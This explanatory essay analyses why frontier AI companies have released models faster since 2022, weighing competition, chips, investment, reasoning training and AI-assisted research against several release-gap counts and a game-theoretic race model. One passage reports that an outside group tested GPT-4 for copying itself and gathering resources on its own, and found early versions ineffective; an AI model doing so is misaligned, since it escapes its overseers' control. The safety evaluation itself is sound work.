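# Why AI companies have released models faster since 2022: competition, computing power, money and new training methods

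## How a frontier model gets from chips to the public

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capability available when its developer releases it. Familiar examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Since late 2022, companies have released these models more and more often. People usually attribute this to a race that began when OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The public took to it at once, and rivals have hurried ever since. Four other explanations also fit the broad facts: companies got more chips, investors gave them far more money, a new kind of training let them improve an existing model within months, and AI systems took over some of the labour of building the next one. Each of these would shorten a different part of the work, so it helps to know the order in which the work is done.

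ChatGPT involved little new model-building. OpenAI (2022) tuned it from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year, and put it online with a free chat interface. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) describes a demonstration the day before the launch, at which OpenAI pitched it as an incremental update. According to an account quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2023), some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week; the highest guess was 100,000, and it had a million users within five days.

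### The stages, and which of them wait for one another

Frontier companies publish little about how they make their models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by about 100 experts, lists this among the main gaps in the evidence. The detailed timetables come from smaller, open projects. Two unusually full ones are in *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, and *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. Their largest models have 32 billion and 375 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. These timetables can't tell us how many days each step takes at OpenAI, but the steps should depend on one another in the same way.

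Developing a frontier model starts with accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs that suit the arithmetic of AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Some developers own their chips and others rent them, but preparation can take years either way. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4, reprinted in TechPowerUp's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-4, Claims to Outperform Humans in Certain Academic Benchmarks*, describes two years of rebuilding its training software and designing a supercomputer with Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 as a "test run" of that system a year before GPT-4 came out.

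The biggest training run is too expensive to repeat, so developers first settle the main choices through experiments on small models. The K2 Team, for example, tested how much text a model should process between parameter updates, trying two settings on small models of three different widths. The smaller amount lowered the final training error by 2.7%, 5.1% and 3.4%. On text that the models had not trained on, the gain was about 1% at best and vanished at one width. The team halved the amount for its flagship anyway. Experiments like this can run side by side, and while an earlier model is still in training, if the company has spare chips. They still take calendar time, which published timetables tend to leave out. The Olmo timetable starts with the big run, after the team had worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the K2 Team's chart omits data preparation,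 trial runs and time spent queueing for chips.

Pretraining is the longest stage, taking weeks or months for leading models. The model learns to predict the next piece of text, over trillions of pieces, and each adjustment starts from the parameters left by the previous one. More chips make each adjustment faster, but the adjustments still have to happen in order. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a Swiss model of 70 billion parameters, estimates that pretraining takes about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs once everything works. Problems often interrupt a run. For example, the K2 Team's flagship model had sudden jumps in training error, and the team went back to an earlier saved copy 40 times. In one stretch, the run restarted more than forty times from the same copy and got past the trouble only after going back further.

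The 56-day timetable that the Allen Institute gives for its 32-billion-parameter model shows how lopsided the calendar is:

| Stage | Calendar time | Arrangement of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | about 44.5 days | one run, on 512 GPUs for 9.5 days and then on 1,024 |
| Mid-training (more selective text) | about 1.5 days | two parallel runs, which the team then merged |
| Extension to longer documents | about 1 day | one run |
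| Fine-tuning on worked examples | about 2 days | four parallel runs at different settings |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 18 hours per round of runs, but several days in practice | parallel runs at different settings |
| Reinforcement learning | about 5 days | final runs, with at least a day lost to instability |

The last three rows are post-training, all the training after pretraining that turns the "base model" into a usable assistant or problem solver. It can make a large difference. OpenAI's *GPT-4* announcement reports that the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, but much better after post-training. One newer form, reasoning training, rewards the model for reaching correct answers that a program can check.

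Developers can also do parts of post-training in parallel. For the 375-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model, the team trained five specialist models at once, in search, office work, tool use, science and instruction-following, then merged them in a few minutes. All of post-training took 13.3 days. Developers can also continue post-training after a release. After releasing Olmo 3, the Allen Institute let its best reinforcement-learning run continue for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and released the result as Olmo 3.1. Based on the institute's figures, the second release used about 8% of the chip time that the first had occupied. Frontier companies may well devote a larger share to post-training, but they can also improve an existing model this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation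 when models are used.

Safety testing partly overlaps with these steps. Testers can start on early versions, and in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) OpenAI thanks outside experts for doing so. Testing the final version has to wait until training ends, however, and if testers find a serious problem, the model goes back for more post-training. In the last step, release, the company connects the model to a chat interface, filters and tools, or sells programmers access to it through an application programming interface (API). Companies can also use a model internally before releasing it.

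A company can release models more often without developing each one faster. If each model takes twelve months from first experiment to launch, a company working on one at a time releases one a year, but with three in progress, started four months apart, it releases one every four months. Faster releases can come from shorter stages, from developing more models at once, or from getting several releases out of one pretraining run.

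### The holding period

The holding period is the time between the end of a model's training and its public release. GPT-4 is the standard example. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the model, training finished in August 2022. Willison dates the public announcement to 14 March 2023, so the holding period was between six and a half and seven and a half months, depending on the day in August.

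In August OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to look for dangerous or unreliable behaviour in the model. Its staff repeatedly adjusted the model and had the experts test it again. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own. It found early versions ineffective at this, and never had access to the final one. OpenAI ran internal adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before the announcement.

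The August date for the end of GPT-4's training must refer to pretraining. OpenAI also writes that it used data from ChatGPT to make GPT-4 invent fewer facts, and ChatGPT did not launch until 30 November, so post-training continued for months after August. GPT-4's holding period therefore includes much of its post-training. Later models may spend months in reasoning training, so the length of their holding periods depends heavily on whether one counts from the end of pretraining or the end of post-training. A comparison that uses a different starting point for each model is worthless.

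Part of the wait was deliberate. OpenAI says it spent six months on safety research and testing before launching GPT-4 partly because it worried about "racing dynamics", in which companies cut safety work to keep up with one another. It also hired forecasters with good track records to predict how the manner of release would affect the pace of AI development. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow the field, but OpenAI launched without the further delay. This is the company's own account, and companies have an incentive to describe a delay as caution. Any race that ChatGPT started could have shortened only the wait after pretraining, because GPT-4's pretraining ended three months before ChatGPT appeared.

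### Five explanations and what each predicts

A good explanation of the speed-up ought to predict something that the others do not.

- Competition, or the race explanation: companies released sooner because they feared that rivals would beat them. The holding period is the easiest thing to cut in a hurry, so holding periods should shrink, and releases should bunch in the days and weeks after a rival's launch.
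- Accelerator supply. With more and better chips, a company can run more experiments, finish pretraining earlier and keep more models in progress. The best-supplied companies should then speed up most, whatever their rivals are doing.
- Investment works on everything that money can buy, including staff and data as well as chips. If it is the driver, a company should speed up after its large funding rounds, allowing for the time that it takes to spend the money.
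- Reasoning training lets a company keep improving a base model that it already has. This predicts a break in the pattern around late 2024, when the method reached products, and several releases per base model from then on.
- AI help with AI research: the companies' own models write code and run experiments for the next generation. Earlier models were too weak to help much, so any speed-up from this source should show only from about 2025, and mainly at the companies with the best models.

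The predictions for some of these causes are hard to tell apart. Rivalry would bunch launches together, but so would a new generation of chips that reaches every company in the same quarter, though more loosely. Money and chips rise together because companies spend so much of the money on chips. Google's case helps to separate them because it designs its own accelerators and can pay for them from its existing business without a funding round. Reasoning training and help from AI models are the hardest to separate because they arrive within months of each other, so dates alone can't distinguish them. Who benefits is a better clue, because a training method spreads once other companies learn how it works, whereas help from an unreleased model stays with the company that has it.

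### What counts as a cause

A cause of the speed-up is anything without which releases would have come later. Suppose a company needs a new cluster of chips to train a model by June, and a rival's launch then leads it to release the model in July instead of September. The chips and the rival's launch are both causes, and their shares of the credit need not add up to 100 percent. How much a cause matters depends on how much later releases would have come without it. If another company's chatbot would have set off the same rush six months after ChatGPT did, then ChatGPT's launch made the rush start six months earlier and did little else to speed up releases.

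Cheaper chips could be a common cause of more competition and faster releases. They would let new companies enter the field and let every company train models more often, so the number of rivals and the pace of releases would rise together. If cheaper chips were the only cause of the faster pace, releases would have sped up just as much with fewer rivals, even though an observer might credit the competition.

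A channel is an intermediate step through which a cause works. Suppose ChatGPT's success alarms the directors of a competing company, who raise several billion dollars and buy chips, and the company's next model arrives earlier as a result. The money and chips are real causes, because without them the model would arrive later. But the race had its effect through them, so subtracting them from the race's share understates its effect, whereas the mistake in the common-cause case overstates it.

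The figures can look the same whether competition led companies to buy more chips or they had already planned to, because rivals, money, chips and releases can all rise together in both cases. Dates sometimes help. OpenAI spent two years working on its software and supercomputer, which puts the start of GPT-4's preparation around early 2021. The race that began with ChatGPT therefore cannot have prompted that supercomputer, though some earlier rivalry may have. Chips ordered in 2023 are harder to explain, because the company may have been responding to ChatGPT or following an existing plan. Telling these apart requires evidence that the plan changed, since the order date fits both.

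## How much faster releases have become, by four different counts

Published estimates of the release pace in 2026 run from a new model every day and a half to one every seven weeks. Most of the disagreement comes from what people chose to count. Four measures are worth keeping apart:

- The pooled gap is the time between successive releases by any company in a chosen group.
- The own-lab gap is the time between one company's successive flagship models.
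- The record gap is the time between models that each beat every earlier model from any company.
- The gain per release is how far the average new model moves the best available score.

These counts don't have to change together. If a company splits a year's progress into twice as many releases, the gap between its releases and the gain per release both halve, but its customers end the year with the same model they would have had otherwise.

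### Every release from every company

Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) has the widest list, with 223 language models from ten companies, dated from June 2018 to July 2026. OpenAI accounts for 63 of them. Software compiled the report from other websites in about seven minutes, and Keenable says it does not review the contents. The report is useful for finding dates to check elsewhere, but it is weak evidence by itself.

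Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, used a much shorter list of 67 flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot, running from GPT-4 in March 2023 to 16 July 2026. He counted models that a company launched on the same day as one release. He says he checked his dates against the companies' announcements. However, he writes that Meta had not released a frontier language model since April 2025, whereas Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists Meta's Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 and an update on 9 July. His figure for 2026 therefore slightly understates the pace of releases.

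Two other counts use data from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models. The investment firm ARK calculated the median gap for each year. *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (Tunguz, 2026) counts about 20 releases a month by major companies from November 2025 to August 2026. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, lists 44 models in 2026 up to 18 November: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and seven from Meta.

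| Count | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keenable, ten companies | 17.4 days | 6.6 days | 4.3 days | 3.9 days, to 31 July |
| Segreto, flagships from seven companies | 38 days | 29 days | 14 days | 8 days, to 16 July |
| ARK, medians | 37.5 days | 13.5 days | 17 days | 11 days, early 2026 |
| Tunguz, major companies | | | | 1.5 days, from November 2025 |
| Amar Ujala, four companies | | | | 7.3 days, to 18 November |

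The three counts that go back to 2023 all show a much shorter gap between releases by 2026, but they differ on when it shrank. ARK's median gap grew in 2025, while Segreto's average gap halved. Tunguz finds no upward trend in the pace of releases since November 2025. That is compatible with Segreto's figures if most of the increase came before November, because a yearly average doesn't show when in the year the change happened.

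ARK's use of medians also matters because medians are sensitive to bunching. An average gap is roughly the length of the period divided by the number of releases, so it stays the same however unevenly the releases fall. Suppose companies launch models on five consecutive days and then nothing for a month. The gaps are one, one, one, one and 31 days, so the average is seven days and the median is one. If rivals start timing their launches to coincide, the median can fall without anybody releasing more models.

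### What new companies do to the pooled gap

If *n* companies each release a model every *T* days, together they release *n* models in *T* days, so the pooled gap between releases is *T*/*n*. Three companies that each release a model every 120 days have a pooled gap of 40 days. If five more companies join at the same pace, the pooled gap drops to 15 days, even though no company has become faster.

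When companies have different gaps between releases, the pooled gap is one divided by the sum of their release rates. A company that releases every 100 days, for example, has a rate of 0.01 releases per day.

Segreto thinks new companies entering the market explain most of the fall in his pooled gap, but the split looks more even in his figures, at least since 2024. OpenAI's average gap between releases was 103 days in 2024, 52 in 2025 and 35 in 2026, and Anthropic's was 116, 55 and 29. Adding their rates gives one release every 55 days in 2024 and one every 16 in 2026. All seven companies together went from one every 29 days to one every eight. OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of them a newcomer, therefore supplied about half of the extra releases between 2024 and 2026.

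The other half is a mixture of new companies entering and faster work by the remaining five. New companies must account for some of it, because Epoch AI's table has no model from xAI before December 2024 and none from Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, before July 2025. Segreto also notes that adding Alibaba, Mistral and two more Chinese companies to his list would shorten the pooled gap further.

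### Models that set a record

A stricter count includes only releases that beat the best existing model. This requires a common scale, and the most convenient one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score per model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch AI used the index to measure how long each model stayed in first place. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, at 98 days. From Claude 3 Opus up to June 2026, 17 models held first place, for a median of about seven weeks.

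In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, first place moved from one company to another only nine times in more than two years. The table has 17 records after GPT-4, but in the other eight OpenAI beat a model of its own. For example, o3-pro passed o3, then GPT-5 passed o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro passed GPT-5. According to The Decoder's earlier *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times and competition has become much fiercer, but that overstates how often companies overtook each other.

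Some changes in the lead are also too small to mean much. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's year on top by 0.3 points, although each score was uncertain by several points. If Opus had scored slightly lower, GPT-4 would have led for another 40 days, until OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024. In June 2026 ProPakistani (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro on the index by 161 to 160. Epoch AI's study of time on top then put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, and by September Fable 5 led again, by 0.8. Neither model had changed, but Epoch AI recalculates the index as it adds tests and models, which shifts old scores slightly each time.

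How long a model stays in first place also depends on how close together the companies are. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses scores from Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models and vote for the better one. The top four models spanned about 97 points in the report's previous edition, but were within 25 points of each other by March 2026. With gaps that small, an ordinary update is enough to take first place, so leads would get shorter even if no company released models more often.

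Unlike the release counts, the number of records per year rose sharply between 2023 and 2024 and has changed little since. Epoch AI's table, which runs to 13 August 2026, has one record in 2023, six in 2024, seven in 2025 and four in 2026. The 2026 pace is equivalent to six or seven a year.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ECI records | 6 | 7 | 4, to 13 August |
| Rise in the top score | 16.5 points | 12.4 points | 7.4 points |
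| Rise per record | 2.7 points | 1.8 points | 1.9 points |
| Flagship releases counted by Segreto | 12 | 24 | 23, to 16 July |
| Rise per flagship release | 1.4 points | 0.5 points | 0.3 points |

Two models account for most of the 2024 figures. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, added more than six points each, and the other four records of that year averaged about one. Since then the typical record has added about two points. (The index has risen by 14 points a year since those models appeared, against six for models without reasoning training.)

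The bottom row shows how releases could double while records stayed level. Companies now release about four times as many flagships per year as in 2024, and the average one moves the top score by about a quarter as much. Many of these models aim to be cheaper than the leader or come from a company that is catching up, and neither kind raises the top score, so the smaller average gain doesn't mean that the models are worse.

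Tunguz gets a similar result from Artificial Analysis's index, which uses different units from Epoch AI's. He finds that gains of three points or more came a median of about 3.5 months apart, with smaller gains in between.

How much the gap between records has shrunk depends on the index, however. Keenable gives the average of the last five gaps between record-setting models on a third index, from the website temperature2. That average fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 at the end of 2025, then rose to 28 by July 2026. The same calculation on Epoch AI's table gives 58, 48 and 41 days for the same dates. Over the whole period, the average fell by about 80% on temperature2's index and about 30% on Epoch AI's. Epoch AI publishes its method, data and error ranges, which is a good reason to prefer its figure.

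### The gap within one company

The own-lab gap comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "companies are releasing models faster". It depends on which models count as flagships, and Segreto counted generously. Epoch AI's dates reproduce his 55 days for Anthropic in 2025 if one includes Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's small, cheap model, and his 29 days for 2026 if one includes two mid-size models, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5.

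A less subjective method is to count a release only if it scores higher than all of the same company's earlier releases. The table does this using Epoch AI's scores. Each cell gives the number of such releases and, in brackets, the average time since the company's previous one.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 (129 days) | 5 (72 days) | 3 (44 days) |
| Anthropic | 3 (147 days) | 5 (80 days) | 4 (49 days) |
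| Google | 3 (121 days) | 4 (86 days) | 2 (134 days) |

OpenAI's release rate has stayed about the same, with five releases in 2024, five in 2025 and a pace of about five a year in 2026. This count is more reliable than the average wait, which seems to shrink by two thirds from 2024 to 2026. The 2024 average includes the 392 days between GPT-4 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and the 2026 average leaves out a wait that was still running on 13 August, when OpenAI had gone 112 days without beating GPT-5.5 Pro.

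Anthropic did keep getting faster, from three releases a year to a pace of six or seven. Google shows no clear trend, and Segreto also found that the gap between its releases widened in 2026. Google has been busier since the period the table covers, releasing four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

This rule is a bit harsh on OpenAI. In July 2026, its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.4 points above the standard GPT-5.5 but slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive version. Someone who pays for the standard model would call that an improvement. Comparing standard models only with standard models, and Pro only with Pro, would count it, but would require matching up product lines that companies keep renaming.

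### Tiers, previews and the releases of November 2026

Companies now sell several versions of each model generation at different prices and often release a preview before the final version, which both add to the count. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro appears three times in Epoch AI's table, as versions from March, May and June 2025, and the May version scored lower than the March one. The June version was a preview, and Google released the final version 12 days later.

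Amar Ujala's list of 44 models has the same problem. Six of Google's 11 belong to its cheaper Flash or Flash-Lite lines, and OpenAI launched five of its 14 on just two days. The choice of small models also seems arbitrary, since the list includes GPT-5.4 mini but not GPT-5.4 nano, which OpenAI released the same day.

According to the newspaper, 12 of the 44 came out in the six weeks up to 18 November. That is one every three and a half days, compared with one every nine days earlier in the year. The dates below for the busiest part of that period are from TecAdmin (2026), a technology site that says it took them from the companies' pages. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese weekly digest, gives the same date for OpenAI's release and links to the company's announcement.

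| Date | Company | Models | What they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | One underlying model. Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and only vetted organisations can use it |
| 10 November | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google's most capable reasoning model, in preview for cyber defenders since late October |
| 12 November | Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Fast everyday model that replaces the Flash line |
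| 16 November | Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | Cheaper flagship with 2.4 trillion parameters |
| 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Top model and everyday model |
| 18 November | Google | Gemini 4 Neon | Priced between Hydrogen and Carbon's standard rate |

That makes eight models in ten days. Treating Fable and Mythos as one model leaves seven, and counting each company's launches on a given day as one release leaves six. Counting only each company's top model leaves four. As for records, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index, taking first place from Gemini 4 Carbon. The count would be higher than eight if it included several releases that PYMNTS covers but TecAdmin's table omits, such as Meta's very cheap Muse Ember, a security model that OpenAI offers only to approved customers,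 and low-cost models from Thinking Machines Lab and Baidu.

Carbon's release date also depends on whether its preview counts. Google made Carbon generally available one day after Anthropic launched its new model, which could look like a response to a rival, but Google had it ready in preview about two weeks earlier.

### Choosing a measure

The pooled gap is the right measure of how often the public, or a government agency that wants to test each model, has to deal with a new one. It is useful as evidence that companies work faster only if the list of companies stays fixed. The own-lab gap is better evidence of that, provided it uses the same rule for flagships in every year and appears alongside the number of releases. Whether capability is improving faster depends on the yearly rise in the top score, and hardly at all on the number of releases. Time on top mostly measures how closely matched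 the companies are. None of these averages can show whether one company hurried because of another.

The ECI and the yearly figures above all start in 2023, so they cannot be used to compare release speed before and after ChatGPT's launch. Segreto gives one interval that starts earlier, the 29 months that he says OpenAI took to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Epoch AI dates GPT-3 to 28 May 2020, which would make the interval more than 33 months. It covers only one company and skips GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. In the record data, the slow year was 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT came out, and the jump in records came in 2024.

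## What the race explanation claims, premise by premise

The race explanation is easy to state in a sentence, but written out in full it needs four premises.

1. Companies hold finished or nearly finished models that they could release sooner.
2. A rival's launch raises the cost of waiting.
3. Companies respond by releasing sooner.
4. These earlier releases account for the lasting fall in release gaps.

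Even if companies sometimes rush a model out to answer a rival, those rushes may not explain why the gaps between releases are so much shorter in 2026 than they were in 2023.

### Whether companies have models waiting

GPT-4 is the clearest example of a wait between training and release, although OpenAI spent part of those seven months on post-training. Companies rarely publish when they stopped training a model, so outsiders can't say how long the wait was for most later models.

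The words "nearly finished" make the premise easier to satisfy, because a company can stop post-training early and release what it has. The model will be worse than it would have been after the remaining weeks of work, but the company can make up some of the loss with an update.

The longer a company holds finished models before release, the more often it has one it could release early. A company that finishes one model a year and holds each for seven months has one waiting 58% of the time. If it holds each for one month, that falls to 8%. So a company that has already shortened its holding period has much less room to react to the next surprise.

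### What waiting costs

The best evidence about customers comes from Vercel, a web hosting company whose AI Gateway service connects applications to models from many companies. The gateway handles more than 100 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a month, so Vercel can see which models its customers use. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*, an article from November 2026, quotes the latest figures. More than half of requests to language models went to models under two months old, up from fewer than three in ten. A typical model's use peaks within a month of release and has a half-life of about six weeks. Within a month of the peak, three in four teams that used the model had switched to another. Of these, four in five chose a newer model and six in ten chose another company's. So out of every 100 teams using a model at its peak, about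 45 switched to another company's model within a month and 30 switched to another model from the same company.

A delay takes up a larger share of a model's time in the lead when that time is short. Suppose a rival will overtake a model on a fixed date. Releasing the model a week late shortens its lead by 2% if it would have led for a year, but by 17% if it would have led for 41 days, the average that Tunguz (2026) gives for a frontier model in *The AI Colander*.

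However, there are good reasons to discount Vercel's figures. Vercel earns money from the gateway, and constant switching is the best argument for buying one. Clubic points out that gateway customers are only part of the market, and that they chose a tool whose main attraction is easy switching. Large customers also use more than 30 models on average, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, so "moving on" may often mean changing how much work each model gets. Some of the result also follows from the method, since use always falls after a peak. More frequent releases also put more traffic on new models, even if customers are no keener on novelty, because there are more new models to choose from. The rise from three in ten requests to over half could therefore be an effect of faster releases as much as a cause.

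Customers who leave a model don't always leave the company that makes it. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* describes Vercel's data for August 2026, when nine in ten teams using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cut back. More of them moved to Opus 5, another Anthropic model at roughly half the price per token, than to any other model. Anthropic took 64% of all spending on Vercel's gateway that month and at least 61% every month since December. By the November report, its share had halved to about 32%. OpenAI's share rose only from about 9% to 15% over the whole period, so most of what Anthropic lost went to companies other than OpenAI. Apparently a company can keep its customers for most of a year and then lose half its share in a couple of months.

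It isn't clear that launch dates had much to do with those losses. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two days before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at the same price, and in the first 12 days Astra took 7.7% of gateway spending against Fable's 3.7%. A two-day lead is too short to show much about delays of months, but customers were plainly choosing on something other than who came first. Price matters too. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese company that sells cheap models, went from under 1% of the gateway's tokens in April to second place in July, and took most of the share that Google lost. Tunguz's *Model Release Exhaustion* finds that 84% of tokens on OpenRouter, a similar gateway, go to models that are not state of the art. A rival's new flagship changes little for those customers. They also bring in little of the money. In August,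 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, handled 56% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway but accounted for 14% of spending.

Releasing a model late could hurt a company more if customers are loyal. a16z's *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect*, from a venture capital firm that invests in AI, compares groups of developers by the month in which they started using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those who started in June 2025 tended to stay, while nearly all of those who started a few months later left. The firm's explanation is that the first model to do a job well keeps the people who needed that job done. If so, a late company loses those customers for good, whereas it can use its next model to win back customers who switch often, like Vercel's teams. Tunguz's figures suggest that most customers switch, since models keep between under 10% and about 40% of their users after five months.

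Rival models are close enough in quality for people to switch. Stanford HAI reports that Anthropic leads OpenAI by 22 points on Arena, which scores models with a formula like the one used for chess ratings. Under that formula, a 22-point lead means people prefer Anthropic's answer about 53% of the time.

### Whether companies respond by hurrying

Even if waiting hurts a company more after a rival's launch, the company won't necessarily release sooner. If its model would come second, it may prefer to keep training until the model can come first, which delays the release. It may also wait for a quieter week. Google did hurry to announce its chatbot Bard after ChatGPT's success, but one famous case can't show how common that response is.

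Crowding matters, at least for small developers. Liu, Kang and Yang (2026), in *Racing to Release*, studied 66,935 models that developers had adapted from popular base models and shared on the website Hugging Face. Holding downloads constant, each month of delay after the base model's release was associated with about 3% fewer "likes" from users. Doubling the number of competing variants released in the same week was associated with about 4.5% fewer, roughly the same as a six-week delay. Likes are a poor stand-in for customers, and the findings may not apply to frontier companies, which have marketing departments. Still, the two effects conflict, because developers who respond quickly to a launch also release in the busiest week.

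The standard argument that competitors will hurry anyway comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* is the teams' enmity, or how much they mind losing.

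Suppose that the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and one of them cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*. Its chance of winning goes up by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

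*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. With *µ* = 1 and the highest enmity, *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose one fifth, and the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity brings the risk down to zero for two teams and to 60% for five. Knowledge makes matters worse. If the two teams at full enmity know their own capabilities, or everybody's, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

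If "safety" means the weeks of testing before a launch, the model supports the claim that companies shorten testing when they have rivals. It probably overestimates the effect, because it assumes a single race with a single prize. In the real market, a company that loses first place can regain it a few weeks later, so losing is less bad and *e* should be lower.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, paired them and had each play a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and about nine on average. Whoever had gone further won 100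 units of experimental money, far more than the rounds paid. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, a risk that grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The data didn't support either of the two predictions the researchers had registered in advance. People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as people facing 60%, and a separate test of risk appetite didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The strongest was that people tended to copy their rivals. When two players were level and a participant had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 80 to 90% higher if the rival had just played Unsafe.

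The title's claim about falling behind has weaker support. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead was associated with about 21% or 26% lower odds of playing Unsafe, depending on whether the analysis included the player's first move. Only the 26% reduction was statistically significant, and barely. For participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates suggest the opposite, with leaders more likely to play Unsafe again.

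The researchers acknowledge that these patterns came from exploratory analysis and don't establish cause. The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it can't show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition. Unsafe paid more in every round whatever the other player did, and some people would presumably have chosen it for that reason alone. The experiment is modest evidence that people speed up when a rival does. The players were also online volunteers, 44% of them South African, playing a short game for small sums, whereas a board deciding whether to launch an expensive product has to consider legal and reputational risks.

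### Why earlier releases cannot keep the gaps short

Even if companies do have models waiting and release them early whenever a rival launches, the gaps between releases wouldn't stay short. For example, a company might have a new model ready every twelve months and hold each one for seven months. If a rival's launch led it to cut the holding period to one month after its second model, the third would come out six months after the second, but later models would again be twelve months apart.

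| Model ready | Release with a seven-month hold throughout | Release with a one-month hold from the third model |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | Month 7 | Month 7 |
| Month 12 | Month 19 | Month 19 |
| Month 24 | Month 31 | Month 25 |
| Month 36 | Month 43 | Month 37 |

The gap between the second and third releases falls from twelve months to six, but every later gap is twelve months. By month 43 the company has released four models on either schedule.

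The gap between two releases is the time between the dates when the models were ready, plus any change in the holding period. A constant holding period adds nothing to the gap, whatever its length. Since the holding period can't fall below zero, a company's total cuts can't exceed the holding period it started with. For example, if a company finishes a model every twelve months and starts with a six-month holding period, cutting one month per model produces six gaps of eleven months, after which the gaps return to twelve. Releasing unfinished previews raises the limit slightly, but a company can make that change only once.

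The gap between releases has shrunk much too far for shorter holding periods alone to explain it. By Segreto's count, OpenAI's average gap between flagships fell from 103 days in 2024 to 35 in 2026. To cut 68 days from every gap this way, OpenAI would have to make each holding period 68 days shorter than the last. Even a holding period as long as GPT-4's would be gone after about three releases, or three and a half months at the 2026 pace.

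So a lasting fall in a company's own gaps between releases has to come from shorter development cycles, more teams working in parallel or smaller steps between models. Defenders of the race explanation can fairly reply that competition can cause all three. Smaller steps are the easiest, since a company afraid of losing customers can split a year's progress into more releases without buying more chips. The average gain per flagship has fallen since 2024, as one would expect if companies were doing this, though cheaper product lines and new training methods would also produce that fall. A worried company can also run more teams in parallel by moving staff and accelerators from other projects, and it can shorten the development cycle by raising money on the strength of the race and spending it on chips.

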